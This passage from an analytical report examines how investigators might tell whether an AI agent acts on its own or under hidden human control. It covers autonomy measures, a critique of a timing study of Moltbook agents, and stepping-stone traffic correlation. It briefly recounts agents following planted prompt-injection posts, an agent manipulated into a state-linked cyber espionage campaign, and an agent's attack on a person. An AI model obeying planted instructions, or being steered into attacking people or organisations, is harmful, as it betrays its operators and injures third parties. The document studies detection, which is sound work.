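A* is the information that the system's current state gives about its next state. A is whatever part of that information remains once the environment is known. The full version of A conditions on both the environment's current state and its history. For Gaussian variables, A is half of G-autonomy when both measures use the same history.

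Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A when the system cannot influence its environment and the two do not act jointly. They recommend A* when the system fully controls its environment, because conditioning on E would then discount what the system itself caused. If the system and environment influence each other, one cannot tell from the observed correlations which of them caused those correlations.

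Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, show how the measures fit together. They take the information that system and environment jointly give about the next state and divide it in two ways:

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

The first division attributes to the system whatever both the system and the environment could have predicted, and the second attributes it to the environment. The term I(S′; E | S), called non-closure, is the new information that arrives from outside the system. It is the transfer entropy from the environment to the system with one step of history. When it is zero, the system is informationally closed.

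Four invented agents show how the measures behave. Each makes a yes-or-no choice every hour, and "usually" means nine times in ten.

| Agent | A* (bits) | A (bits) | Non-closure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually repeats its own last choice; the environment is unrelated | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Copies, an hour late, a website that usually keeps its last setting | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Always matches the website within the hour; both usually keep their last setting | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
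| Reverses its last choice whenever an outside coin lands heads | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A distinguishes the self-driven agent from the late copier, but A* does not. No calculation on the record can show whether the agent that matches the website within the hour is copying the website or the website is displaying the agent's choices, because both arrangements produce the same record. In the last row, A exceeds A* because neither the agent's state nor the coin predicts anything alone, as in the earlier XOR example.

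The zero for non-closure in the third row could also mislead. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a system can be informationally closed without being causally independent, as long as its own state already predicts any influence from outside. The earlier agent that posts at seven every morning on its operator's orders can therefore count as closed.

The difference A* − A is called non-trivial informational closure, and some researchers take it as a sign that a system models its environment. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, warns that a large value does not guarantee that little information is flowing in. For example, the late copier has a difference of 0.53 bits and an inflow of 0.47 bits.

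Krakauer and colleagues also use these quantities to find a system's boundary. They add outside variables to the system one at a time and stop when another variable no longer improves the system's prediction of its own future. For the late copier, this procedure would add the website, since A* for the pair is 1 bit and non-closure falls to zero. The resulting "individual" would contain both the agent and the website it obeys. That might be a useful hint that two accounts belong together, but it would be a poor way to decide where the agent ends. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives up mechanism for generality, and that the choice of time scale matters.

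Barnett and Seth (2021) develop a related idea, dynamical independence, for large-scale descriptions of a system that follow their own laws. An agent's weekly publishing pattern might be such a description if knowing the details of individual tool calls didn't improve predictions based on the pattern's own past. This still wouldn't show who had set the pattern.

### From self-prediction to internal origin

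It is tempting to treat a high score as evidence that an agent's behaviour came from inside it. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The agent's past improves the prediction of its next action beyond what the recorded outside variables provide.
2. Those variables include every outside source that influenced both the agent's past and its next action.
3. If no outside source explains the link between the agent's past and its next action, then something the agent carried forward inside itself explains it.
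4. Whatever the agent carried forward also began inside it.

A high self-prediction score supports only the premise about prediction, so it does not by itself show that the action originated inside the agent. A hidden controller makes the second premise false, because the controller shaped both the past and the next action and is missing from the record. A planted memory makes the fourth premise false, because someone else wrote the instruction, even though the agent does carry it forward.

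A small calculation shows how badly a missing controller can distort the result. Suppose someone sends an agent instructions whose strength, C, changes slowly, and the agent copies the last instruction with a small error:

C(t) = 0.9 C(t − 1) + noise

X(t) = C(t − 1) + noise of variance 0.1

C has an overall variance of 1, so its own noise has a variance of 0.19. The agent has no memory and starts nothing itself. An investigator who sees only X would calculate its G-autonomy as follows:

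1. With no outside variables to use, the error variance is simply the variance of X, which is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1.
2. The covariance between X and its previous value is 0.9, because consecutive instructions resemble each other.
3. Using the previous value of X therefore removes 0.9² / 1.1, or about 0.736, from the error variance and leaves about 0.364.
4. G-autonomy is ln(1.1 / 0.364), or about 1.11 nats.

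If the investigator also has a record of C, the last instruction alone reduces the error variance to 0.1. The agent's past cannot reduce it further, because the remaining error is fresh noise. G-autonomy is then ln(0.1 / 0.1), which is zero.

Using the agent's entire past makes the mistake slightly worse, lowering the error variance to about 0.348 and raising G-autonomy to about 1.15. A noisy record of the controller helps only partly. If the investigator has a log of C with added noise of variance 1, the last log entry alone leaves an error variance of 0.6, and adding the agent's previous value lowers it to about 0.309. G-autonomy is still about 0.66 nats, even though the agent contributes only copying errors.

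Now suppose C is a slowly changing variable in the agent's own memory. The equations are the same, so the investigator's measurements of X have the same statistics as before. The investigator could not tell the two cases apart even with a longer record or a better estimator.

The score is more informative when an investigator suspects a particular source of controlling the agent and calculates the score with and without that source's record. A fall from 1.11 to zero shows that the record accounts for all the apparent self-prediction. Even then, the source might be following the agent rather than controlling it, as might the website in the table.

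### A random-number generator, a clock and a long memory

The measures also give odd results when there is no hidden control. Suppose an agent decides each hour whether to post by drawing a random bit from a generator on its own machine. If the boundary includes the generator, no outside source affects the choice. But past choices don't predict the next one, so A*, A and G-autonomy are all zero. They would also be zero if a stranger tossed a coin each hour and sent the agent the result, provided the investigator didn't record the tosses.

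The score can change if the investigator records more of the machine. Most software generators deterministically calculate each number from a stored internal state. If S includes that state, it fully determines the next bit, and A* can reach its maximum. Two investigators could therefore give the same agent opposite scores if one recorded its posts and the other recorded its memory.

The opposite problem arises when an agent acts like a clock. If it posts every second hour, its last choice fully determines its next one. A* is then 1 bit, the highest possible value for a yes-or-no choice, and G-autonomy is infinite because the prediction error is zero, though few people would call a clock highly autonomous. If the investigator counts the time of day as part of the environment, A falls to zero because the time already predicts each post. Neither score depends on whether the timer runs inside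 the agent or a person sends a prompt every second hour.

When a system has a long memory, anyone calculating A must decide how much of the environment's history to include. Albantakis studied this in small artificial neural networks that evolved to follow a path on which symbols marked left and right turns. In one version of the task, each symbol always had the same meaning. In two others, the meanings changed from trial to trial, so an agent could do well by learning and remembering them. Among the 97 agents that could complete every path, A calculated with four steps of sensor history was close to zero when the meanings were fixed and about 1 bit in the other two versions.

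That bit was probably the remembered meaning of a symbol, which the agent had learned from its environment shortly before. Albantakis expects it might disappear if the calculation included more sensor history. With enough history, A may reflect only the random noise within the system's own parts. Bertschinger (2009), in a research summary also titled *Autonomy*, reports that measured autonomy is closely related to memory.

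The same thing would happen with a planted instruction. Suppose a web page randomly shows one of two addresses to each of many copies of an agent. Each copy saves the address it was shown and sends a report there every week. Across the copies, this week's address predicts next week's perfectly, so A* is 1 bit. If the record of the environment covers only the past week, A is also 1 bit and the agents look fully self-determined, but A is zero if the record goes back to the day they read the page.

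The length of the history thus in effect sets the date at which the agent's boundary begins. An investigator who sets no date would have to include the operator's first instructions and the model's training data in the history, and hardly anything could then count as the agent's own. Albantakis argues against discounting memory altogether, because memory frees a system from responding only to what is in front of it. This is sensible for studying intelligent behaviour, but an investigation of hidden control has to look at where a particular memory came from, which cannot be determined from the size of A.

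### Perturbing the system instead of watching it

The same record of behaviour can fit both an internal and an external cause, so several researchers propose disturbing the system to see what changes. Bertschinger and colleagues defined a "causal" version of their measure for systems whose interaction structure is known. It distinguishes correlations caused by the system from those caused by the environment, except when the two act jointly.

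In the hidden-controller example, intervention can distinguish an external controller from an internal one. Suppose an investigator could overwrite everything inside the agent's boundary with random values. If the controller C is outside, the agent's next action still follows C, and the overwritten values give no information about that action. The interventional version of G-autonomy is then zero, even though the investigator has never seen C. If C is inside, the investigator has overwritten it too, and the agent's next action follows the new value. Knowing this value reduces the error variance from 1.1 to 0.1, for a score of ln 11, or about 2.4 nats. The observational score was 1.11 in both cases.

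This works only if the investigator changes the whole internal state. Overwriting only the agent's last post would give zero in both cases, because X never depends directly on its own previous value. With a deployed agent, the investigator would therefore need access to its memory files and any other stored state. A controller who noticed the experiment could also respond to it. Replaying a decision with one input changed is a more limited version of this experiment.

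Albantakis compared observational and interventional scores for the 97 evolved agents. The observational version of A hardly varied among agents that had evolved on the same task. The interventional version, which set the sensors and internal nodes to all their possible states, varied considerably because agents that solved the task equally well had different internal wiring. Albantakis sees little reason to prefer observational measures when the causal network is known. But none of these agents had a hidden controller, so the variation shows that a low interventional score does not by itself indicate outside control.

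Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, suggest measuring how much a system depends on the information it has about its environment by disturbing the relationship between the two and comparing survival. They imagine birds that remember where they have hidden food in a forest. If the birds are moved to random places, they cannot find their food, and more of them die within a year. Rocks moved between fields last as long as before. Applying the test to a software agent would first require defining survival. The test would also identify useful information rather than control, since the birds depend on a forest that does not direct them.

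### Integrated information and its cost

The most elaborate proposal based on perturbation uses integrated information, written Φ. It comes from a theory of consciousness, but researchers also use it as a measure of autonomy without relying on that part of the theory. In *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (Marshall, Kim and colleagues, 2017), a system is autonomous if its parts constrain one another as a single whole and maintain a stable boundary. The calculation has four main steps:

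1. Set the system to each of its possible states and record the probabilities of the states that follow.
2. For every group of elements, work out how its current state constrains the system's previous and next states.
3. Divide the system in two, replace the signals across the cut with noise, and measure how much these constraints change.
4. Repeat for all possible cuts. Φ is the change caused by the least damaging one.

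If some cut changes nothing, Φ is zero and the supposed system is not a unified whole. Comparing Φ for different sets of elements gives a causal boundary around a set whose Φ is higher than that of slightly larger or smaller sets.

Marshall and colleagues applied this to a model of cell division in fission yeast. The model has nine proteins, each either present or absent. One of them only sends signals to the others, so they treated it as an outside input. In the final state of the cycle, the other eight formed an integrated whole with Φ = 0.431. They then analysed a "backbone" network, which has only the connections needed to reproduce the same sequence of states. Its Φ was zero, even though the two networks behave identically during the normal cycle.

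In the yeast model, only the input protein, and not the eight proteins themselves, could produce the second state in the cycle, so Marshall and colleagues left that state's Φ undefined. With the complete wiring available, the analysis revealed that this step came from outside. A record of the normal cycle alone would not have revealed it.

Φ measures how unified a system is, not whether it is free from instructions. The calculation holds everything outside the chosen system fixed, so a highly integrated agent could have a high Φ while obeying every message it received. Φ is always zero for a network whose signals travel in only one direction. A typical language model processes its input in one direction through its layers each time it produces a fragment of text, so at that level of analysis it would score zero with or without a hidden prompter. The deployed agent also feeds its output back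 through files and tools, so its score would depend on which of those the analyst included.

The method is also impractical for language models. Marshall and colleagues note that it requires heavy computation and either extensive data from perturbations or an established model of every element. Eight on-off elements have 256 possible states and can be divided into two groups in 127 ways. Forty have about 1.1 trillion states and 550 billion such divisions. Language models have vastly more elements, most of which can take many more than two values.

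Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, avoided this problem by simplifying both the measure and the system. They studied infinitely large networks in which all units within a region have the same connections, so a few equations describe the whole network. One network had an "agent" region that was connected to itself and an "environment" region that was not. Near the critical point, where the network is most sensitive to small changes, the agent alone was the most integrated system when the strength of its coupling to the environment was 0.8. At 1.2, the most integrated system was the agent and environment together.

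Aguilera and Di Paolo had expected a measure of autonomy to scale with a system's size. Their method makes very large systems tractable, but it depends on a uniformity that no deployed agent has. The shift in the boundary could also conceal a hidden controller. As in Krakauer and colleagues' procedure, an agent that exchanges strong signals with its controller could merge with it into a single unit, and the outside influence would then count as internal.

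Researchers are still developing these ideas on very small systems. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) proposes information measures of self-determination and illustrates them in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The researcher can see every cell and restart the grid from any state, but an investigator without access to a company's servers can do neither with an AI agent and may know only when an account was active.

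## Telling scheduled agents from human-prompted ones by their timing

An outsider who can see only when an account posts can still look for signs of a timer or a person behind it. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who prompts it at odd moments should disturb that rhythm. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used this idea to estimate how much of the activity on Moltbook, the social network for agents, came from people, and concluded that people were behind most of the posts that made the site famous. That may well be true, but the timing evidence for it is weak, because both scheduled agents and people can post at regular or irregular intervals.

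### The heartbeat assumption

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and supposedly admitted only agents. Within days, posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete drew worldwide attention. Li recounts that the security firm Wiz then found the site's database open to anyone. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but they belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and the news site 404 Media reported that the flaw let people post directly as any agent. Readers could not tell whether an agent had chosen to write a post, a person had dictated it to the agent, or a person had posted it without running a model.

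Li's method relies on the heartbeat timer of OpenClaw agents. According to Li, Moltbook's instruction file told agents to check the site at intervals of four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at roughly even intervals. Li measured evenness with a standard statistic:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

Gaps of 3, 4, 5 and 4 hours between posts have a mean of 4 hours and a standard deviation of 0.71 hours, so the coefficient of variation is 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a standard deviation of 5.2 hours, so the coefficient is 1.3. Dividing by the mean lets us compare accounts that post every ten minutes with accounts that post every day.

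Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over the fourteen days up to 10 February. Li left comments out of the calculation because an agent can answer a mention without waiting for its heartbeat, and also left out the 82% of accounts with fewer than five posts. Li read a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence.

| Coefficient of variation | Accounts | Share of those scored | Li's reading |
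|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. These groups make up 2.7% and 9.6% of all accounts in the data.

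### Where the famous posts came from

Li then searched for the origins of six themes that had drawn press coverage. For each theme, Li found the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords and looked up the timing of the account that wrote it. Li also compared how common each theme was before and after Moltbook's outage, which began around the end of January because of the security flaw.

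| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in prevalence after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| "Crustafarianism", a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | In between (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
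| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Only four of the six originators had a usable score, and none of the four was clearly regular. Li treats this as validation of the method, but it is weak evidence. About 15% of all the accounts Li scored were regular, so four picked at random would include no regular one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

The fall in prevalence is not decisive evidence either. In a version of the study dated 7 February, Li judged origins by timing and called the source of the anti-human posts mixed. In the final version, dated five days later, Li added a rule that a more than twofold fall also points to human seeding, and reclassified the anti-human posts as human-seeded. The earlier version had already reported a fall of about threefold in these posts, enough to meet the new rule. Mentions of "my human" also fell almost fourfold, which Li attributes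 to an interruption in the platform's own suggestions for what to post. A large fall can therefore have causes other than human prompters leaving, and a theme may also just go out of fashion.

The keyword search also makes it doubtful that Li found the true origins. The keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considered the post too sophisticated for an untrained system and consistent with careful human writing, but any recent language model can produce one like it in seconds.

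Li's evidence of coordination among commenters is stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those collected up to 5 February. Nearly all of their comments with readable timestamps came on that day. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds on the 877 posts where at least two of the four commented. Li infers that one person's script worked through the posts and commented from each account in turn. This comparison of accounts resembles flow correlation, which matches streams of network traffic by their timing and volume.

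The 12-second gap alone does not establish a single controller, because the four accounts mostly targeted new posts with few upvotes, and separate scripts watching the same feed of new posts could also have arrived within seconds of one another. Li found the accounts' comments more varied than usual and took this as a sign of either several operators or deliberately varied prompts. Still, the burst on one day makes some form of coordination very likely. The case also undermines the heartbeat assumption, because Li's best evidence of human control comes from accounts that behaved with mechanical precision.

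### How irregular a scheduled agent can be

The heartbeat assumption skips a step. A timer determines when an agent wakes, and the agent then decides whether to post. Suppose it wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. Dividing one by the other gives

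coefficient of variation = √(1 − p)

The coefficient does not depend on the length of the heartbeat. It falls below 0.5 only when p exceeds 0.75, so an agent counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than three out of four wake-ups. An agent that is more selective about posting looks less autonomous, scoring 0.71 if it posts at half its wake-ups and 0.95 if it posts at a tenth of them.

Under this simple rule, the score never exceeds 1 in the long run, so occasional skipping alone would put an agent in Li's unclear group. Other ordinary habits push the score higher. The invented accounts below show that the score depends little on who decides what to post.

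| Account | Who decides what to post | Coefficient of variation | Class under Li's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts at every four-hour wake-up | The agent | 0 | Autonomous |
| Posts at half of its wake-ups | The agent | 0.71 | Unclear |
| Posts three times, a minute apart, at each four-hour wake-up | The agent | 1.40 | Human-influenced |
| Posts hourly from a laptop that its owner shuts for nine hours each night | The agent | 1.29 | Human-influenced |
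| Publishes its owner's text every four hours by script | The owner | 0 | Autonomous |

Operators could easily do what the last row describes. Zenity Labs notes that someone with an OpenClaw agent on Moltbook can schedule dictated posts at regular intervals. Li acknowledges that a sophisticated operator could imitate a heartbeat this way, but argues that it would take sustained effort. However, a scheduled job takes a few minutes to set up and then runs unattended.

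The heartbeat's length is also in doubt. Zenity Labs found instructions encouraging agents to add Moltbook to a routine that runs every 30 minutes, though these may date from after Li's data. The accompanying file suggested checking the feed every few hours and posting "when you have something to share". An agent that followed this advice would post at only a small fraction of its wake-ups and score close to 1.

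Li's figures fit poorly with a four-hour cycle. The median autonomous account posted 11.3 times a day, almost twice the six posts that one post per four-hour wake-up allows. If these accounts had woken every half hour and decided independently each time whether to post, they would have posted at about 24% of their wake-ups and scored around 0.87, well outside the autonomous range. An even rhythm of about one post every two hours suggests some other schedule. It may come from Moltbook's limit on new accounts, which Zenity Labs found to be one post every two hours. A spam script that posted as soon as the limit allowed would look very regular. Li reports that the site had no rate limits before the breach, so this explanation works only if the limit was introduced soon afterwards.

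Short records cause errors in both directions. An account that is equally likely to post at any moment scores 1 over a long record. With only five posts, it scores below 0.5 between 13% and 20% of the time, depending on which of two common formulas for the standard deviation the analyst uses. Li classified 15.3% of the scored accounts as autonomous. The earlier version of the study classified 26.5% as autonomous, but it accepted accounts with three posts, and a random account with three posts scores below 0.5 between 35% and 50% of the time. Li did not subtract the accounts that would look regular by luck.

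Other researchers have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from irregular timing. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active Moltbook agents that were still posting or commenting near the end of its data. It classed 99 of them as irregular, with coefficients well above 0.7. Their median gaps were under four minutes, and the busiest account produced 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, so the researchers judged the accounts to be automated. Automated accounts can easily combine rapid bursts with long pauses, which gives a high coefficient.

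An agent's timing also depends on the software around the model. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared the timing of requests that web-browsing agents made during tasks. Claude was fast and consistent over repeated trials, Gemini was slow but even, and ChatGPT and AutoGen, a framework for building agents, varied a great deal. The study attributes such differences more to each system's design than to the type of agent. Requests within a task occur on a much shorter timescale than posts on a social network, but anyone who applied a single cutoff to every product would still risk mistaking a difference in software for a difference in control.

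### The outage as a natural experiment

Li had no direct way to check the classification and relied mainly on the outage. Moltbook had reset every agent's login token by the time it came back, so operators had to restore access by hand. Li expected accounts that people actively ran to return sooner than agents whose owners had left them alone. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall.

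The comparison of 87.7% with 36.8% uses an outdated baseline. Both percentages and their test statistic also appear in the earlier version of the study, in which 36.8% of all accounts were irregular. After Li changed the method and added more data, the overall share rose to 54.8%, but the comparison stayed the same. With the newer baseline, the difference would fall from 51 percentage points to 33, and the 87.7% may also change under the new method.

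More seriously, the outage itself can make a regular account look irregular. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours and its record contains nine such gaps and one gap of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the outage. The mean gap is 8 hours and the standard deviation is 12 hours, so the coefficient of variation is 1.5 and the agent counts as human-influenced despite its regular schedule.

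Even an agent that posted every four hours for the full fourteen days, apart from the outage, would have a coefficient of 1.02, because it would have 73 four-hour gaps and one of 44 hours. It would need more than two months of perfectly regular posting to get below 0.5. The study's description of its method includes only one filter on gaps, which removes those shorter than a second, so the outage may have stayed in the data. If it did, no agent that kept to a four-hour schedule on both sides of the outage could have counted as autonomous. Li published the code, so other researchers can rerun the classification without that gap.

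This could also explain the experiment's main result. Accounts that posted before the outage and again just after it have a long gap in their records, whoever ran them. The overall figure also includes accounts that stopped posting before the outage and accounts that joined after it, which don't have this gap. Early returners would then look more irregular than average even if the timing of posts had nothing to do with human control.

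Li also interprets two opposite patterns as support for the method, but a natural experiment can test a method only if some outcome would count against it. Li says the surplus of irregular accounts in the first six hours shows that people returned first. In a separate analysis of shorter periods, the share of autonomous accounts rose from 9.2% between 30 January and 2 February to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February. Li says this happened because scheduled agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before their human operators did. This explanation conflicts with both the first interpretation and the report that every agent's token had been reset.

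The start date of the outage is also unclear. According to Li's method section, the site went offline at 17:35 UTC on 31 January and returned at 13:25 UTC on 3 February, about 68 hours later. Li's introduction gives the start as 1 February, which would make the outage about 44 hours if it began at the same time of day. Li used the January time to separate posts made before the breach from those made after it. If the February date is right, Li left out a day of normal activity when measuring how common each theme was before the outage. If the outage lasted 68 hours, the agent with nine four-hour gaps would score 1.85 instead of 1.5.

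The whole site may not have gone quiet. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, studied a separate archive of Moltbook's first week and found no comments for 41.7 hours from the morning of 31 January. But the archive contained 38,166 posts from the same period, so Eziz suspected missing comment data rather than a full halt. Comments in this archive resume early on 2 February, 33 hours before the restart time Li gives. Li's own data also include 101 comments by the four busiest accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline.

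The outage is a problem for Li's argument either way. If posting stopped, the long gap distorted the scores of regular agents that came back. If much of the posting continued, the outage did not separate scheduled accounts from human-run ones, which the experiment requires it to do.

### Without known cases

The most direct test would use accounts whose operators are known. Researchers could run some agents on their timers alone, prompt others by hand, and count how often the coefficient classified them correctly. Li acknowledges having no such accounts and recommends an experiment of this kind. Without that experiment, the method's false positive rate is unknown, so nobody can calculate how many of the 5,387 accounts labelled human-influenced really were.

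Li looked for indirect confirmation in what the accounts wrote and who owned them. In the earlier version, irregular accounts were more promotional, and their owners more often had no Twitter followers (28.5% among the most irregular accounts, compared with 18.3% among the most regular). Li argued that if the timing score captured only random variation, it should not be systematically related to content or ownership.

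In the final version, both relationships disappeared. The association between timing and content had a Cramér's V of 0.04, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, and the result for ownership was the same. Li now argues that timing and content capture separate aspects of human involvement, since an operator could prompt an agent to advertise on a regular schedule. That is possible, but by the earlier version's standard, the lack of any relationship should have reduced confidence in the score.

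Other results also reversed between versions. In the earlier version, discussions started by autonomous accounts averaged more comments than those started by human-influenced accounts (24.8 versus 21.8). In the final version, they averaged fewer (14.7 versus 24.3). Li had added more data, raised the minimum number of posts and stopped counting comments in the timing score. These changes were reasonable, but a finding that reverses when the analyst adjusts the classification is weak evidence about the effects of human influence.

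Li's claim that human influence fades quickly in conversation relies on the same labels. Posts that started human-influenced discussions averaged 119 words, and replies two levels down averaged 16. In autonomous discussions, opening posts averaged 67 words, direct replies 68, and replies two levels down 38. Li fitted curves to these figures and reported that the distinctive features of a human-influenced discussion halve after 0.58 levels of reply, compared with 0.72 for an autonomous one. But replies on any forum tend to be shorter than the posts they answer, and even a very short reply can follow an instruction from the first post, so shrinking word counts don't show that a person's influence has worn off.

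Li wrote the study in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that it may still contain errors. Some of the problems, such as the old baseline and the outage gap, would be fairly easy to fix, but the lack of known cases would remain.

### Looking for the four-hour rhythm

Eziz tested the heartbeat more directly by looking for a four-hour rhythm in the activity of the whole site. The test records when in a four-hour cycle each comment appeared. A measure called r would be 1 if all comments came at the same point in the cycle and 0 if they were spread evenly across it.

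Eziz found an r of 0.0308 across 220,461 comments posted over 63.5 hours. With so many comments, this tiny unevenness was statistically significant, but it was far too weak to indicate a shared rhythm. Breaking the activity down by frequency also revealed no dominant four-hour cycle.

Individual agents may still have had a heartbeat. If one agent wakes at noon, another at 12:01, and so on, each can wake exactly every four hours while total activity stays flat. Eziz makes the same caveat and notes that the archive did not record individual heartbeats. The result is evidence against a shared rhythm across the site, but Li's method depends on each account having its own rhythm.

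Eziz's data show how much activity happened outside any four-hour schedule. Only about 10% of comments received a direct reply, but the median delay for those replies was 4.55 seconds, and 88% arrived within 30 seconds. Agents that wake every four hours on unrelated schedules would rarely answer each other that fast. Some agents could have responded to notifications, and scripts could have produced other replies. Li avoids this difficulty by leaving out comments, but this also discards most of what the accounts did.

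An investigator could apply the clock test to one account at a time. Suppose an agent wakes every half hour and posts at 9:00, 11:30, 12:00 and 17:30. The gaps of 2.5, 0.5 and 5.5 hours look fairly irregular, with a coefficient of variation of 0.73. But every gap is a multiple of half an hour, so all four posts fall at the same point on a 30-minute dial and r is 1. The clock test can therefore detect a timer even when the agent skips most of its turns, but the coefficient of variation can't.

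The test would need dozens of posts to be reliable, since a few random posts can fall near the same point in the cycle by chance. Variation in how long the agent takes to read and write would blur the pattern, and a changed schedule would shift it. Posts far from the usual point in the cycle would deserve a closer look, although a notification could explain them as well as a human prompt could. A clear pattern would establish only that a timer set off the posts, and the text might still come from the owner.

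For the same reason, regular timing doesn't rule out prompt injection. In Zenity Labs' campaign, agents read the planted posts while browsing the site, often on their own heartbeat, and followed the link. The timing looked normal because the agent's own timer determined when it acted on the outside party's instruction.

### From machine speed to the absence of a person

Investigators also take inhuman speed as evidence that no person was in control. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, studied the first twelve days of Moltbook using timestamps accurate to a fraction of a second, and selected three agents whose "machine signatures" were said to rule out human puppeteering. Such evidence can rule out a person typing each message, since nobody can type a comment every 0.012 seconds, the rate that the busiest account in *Form Without Function* would have required. But a person can start a program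 that posts that fast, choose its targets and tell it what to write.

Lewis's wider argument is about whether agents can observe and describe their own operation and use the results to change their own files. It allows for humans in the chain of causes, but those humans matter a great deal for detecting hidden control.

Anthropic's November 2025 report on a cyber espionage campaign describes an agent that worked at machine speed under human direction. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. The attackers persuaded the model that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. At its busiest, the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than human hackers could have worked.

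People still chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. If a campaign involved 5,000 requests and six human decisions, the decisions would make up about one event in 830. Removing them would barely change the mean or coefficient of variation of the gaps between requests, yet without them the operation might have stopped or taken a different course. A measure that weights every event equally will miss control exercised through a few important choices. Anthropic could say more about the people's role because it ran the service and had access to far more than timestamps.

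An investigator who has only public records faces the same problem in the matplotlib case. The MJ Rathbun account's 59-hour stretch of activity suggests that software was running it, but cannot confirm the operator's denial of ordering the attack on Scott Shambaugh. The coefficient of variation would be especially unhelpful here, because it describes an account's whole record and the dispute concerns one post. Suppose an agent posts every four hours and its operator dictates one extra post, an hour after a scheduled one. With 31 posts in all, the coefficient is 0.15, which is highly regular under Li's thresholds, so the dictated post would be classed as autonomous along with the other thirty. To check the Rathbun operator's denial, an investigator would need the private messages between operator and agent from the hours before the attack appeared.

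## Matching traffic streams to find a remote operator

An investigator who cannot read the messages between an operator and an agent may still be able to observe the traffic that carries them. Network forensics specialists have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because intruders rarely connect straight to their targets. An intruder typically logs in to one compromised machine, goes from there to another, and attacks from the last one, so the victim's records show only the final step. Encryption hides what the intruder types, but not the timing or size of each packet (the small unit in which computers send data). If the traffic entering a machine and the traffic leaving it keep starting and stopping together, the machine is probably a relay. Specialists call this matching flow correlation. It works well on machines that forward data immediately, which an AI agent seldom does.

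### Finding a relay by its pauses

The machines in the middle of such a chain are known as stepping stones. Zhang and Paxson (2000), in *Detecting Stepping Stones*, showed how to find them from timing alone. Their method relies on the unevenness of human typing. About a quarter of keystrokes come at least half a second after the one before, and 15% come at least a full second after. A program on the link between an institution and the wider internet compares pairs of connections as follows:

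1. It marks a connection as idle once no new data have passed for half a second, and records when the idle period ends.
2. It counts two idle periods, one on each connection, as coinciding if they end within 80 milliseconds of each other.
3. It divides the number of coincidences by the number of idle periods on whichever connection had fewer. A result of at least 0.3 makes the pair a candidate.
4. It keeps a candidate only if the same connection always wakes first and enough coincidences come in a row. Two are enough if the relay itself is visible. If more machines may lie hidden between the two connections, the program requires four.
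5. These consecutive coincidences must also amount to at least 2% of the idle periods for a visible relay, or 4% for a hidden chain.

For example, if one connection has 40 idle periods in an hour and another has 60, a relay might produce 25 coincidences, for a ratio of 25/40, or 0.63. Two unrelated connections would produce about 0.1 coincidences on average, because the 60 windows of 160 milliseconds cover less than 0.3% of the hour.

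Zhang and Paxson tested the program on a day of remote-login traffic at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They had found 23 stepping-stone pairs among 3,831 connections by comparing unencrypted text. The program found 21 of them and raised no false alarms. The two it missed lasted 15 and 34 seconds. In five and a half hours of traffic at the University of California, Berkeley, it reported 74 pairs, including 32 that the text comparison had missed but that proved genuine on inspection.

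Zhang and Paxson found more than 100 stepping stones a day on the Berkeley campus. Virtually all were legitimate, which surprised them because they had expected most to belong to intruders. One user regularly logged in from Berkeley to a site in Asia and then back to Berkeley. Zhang and Paxson concluded that a site also needs a policy on which relays to allow. The same applies to agents, since most have an operator who is supposed to send them instructions.

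Timers caused another kind of false alarm. Two sessions of a mail program each sent data about once a second, but at slightly different rates, so they drifted in and out of step. An early version of the detector reported them as a stepping-stone pair. The rule about consecutive coincidences removed this error, but agents that wake on heartbeats could easily produce similar ones.

### How much delay a relay can add

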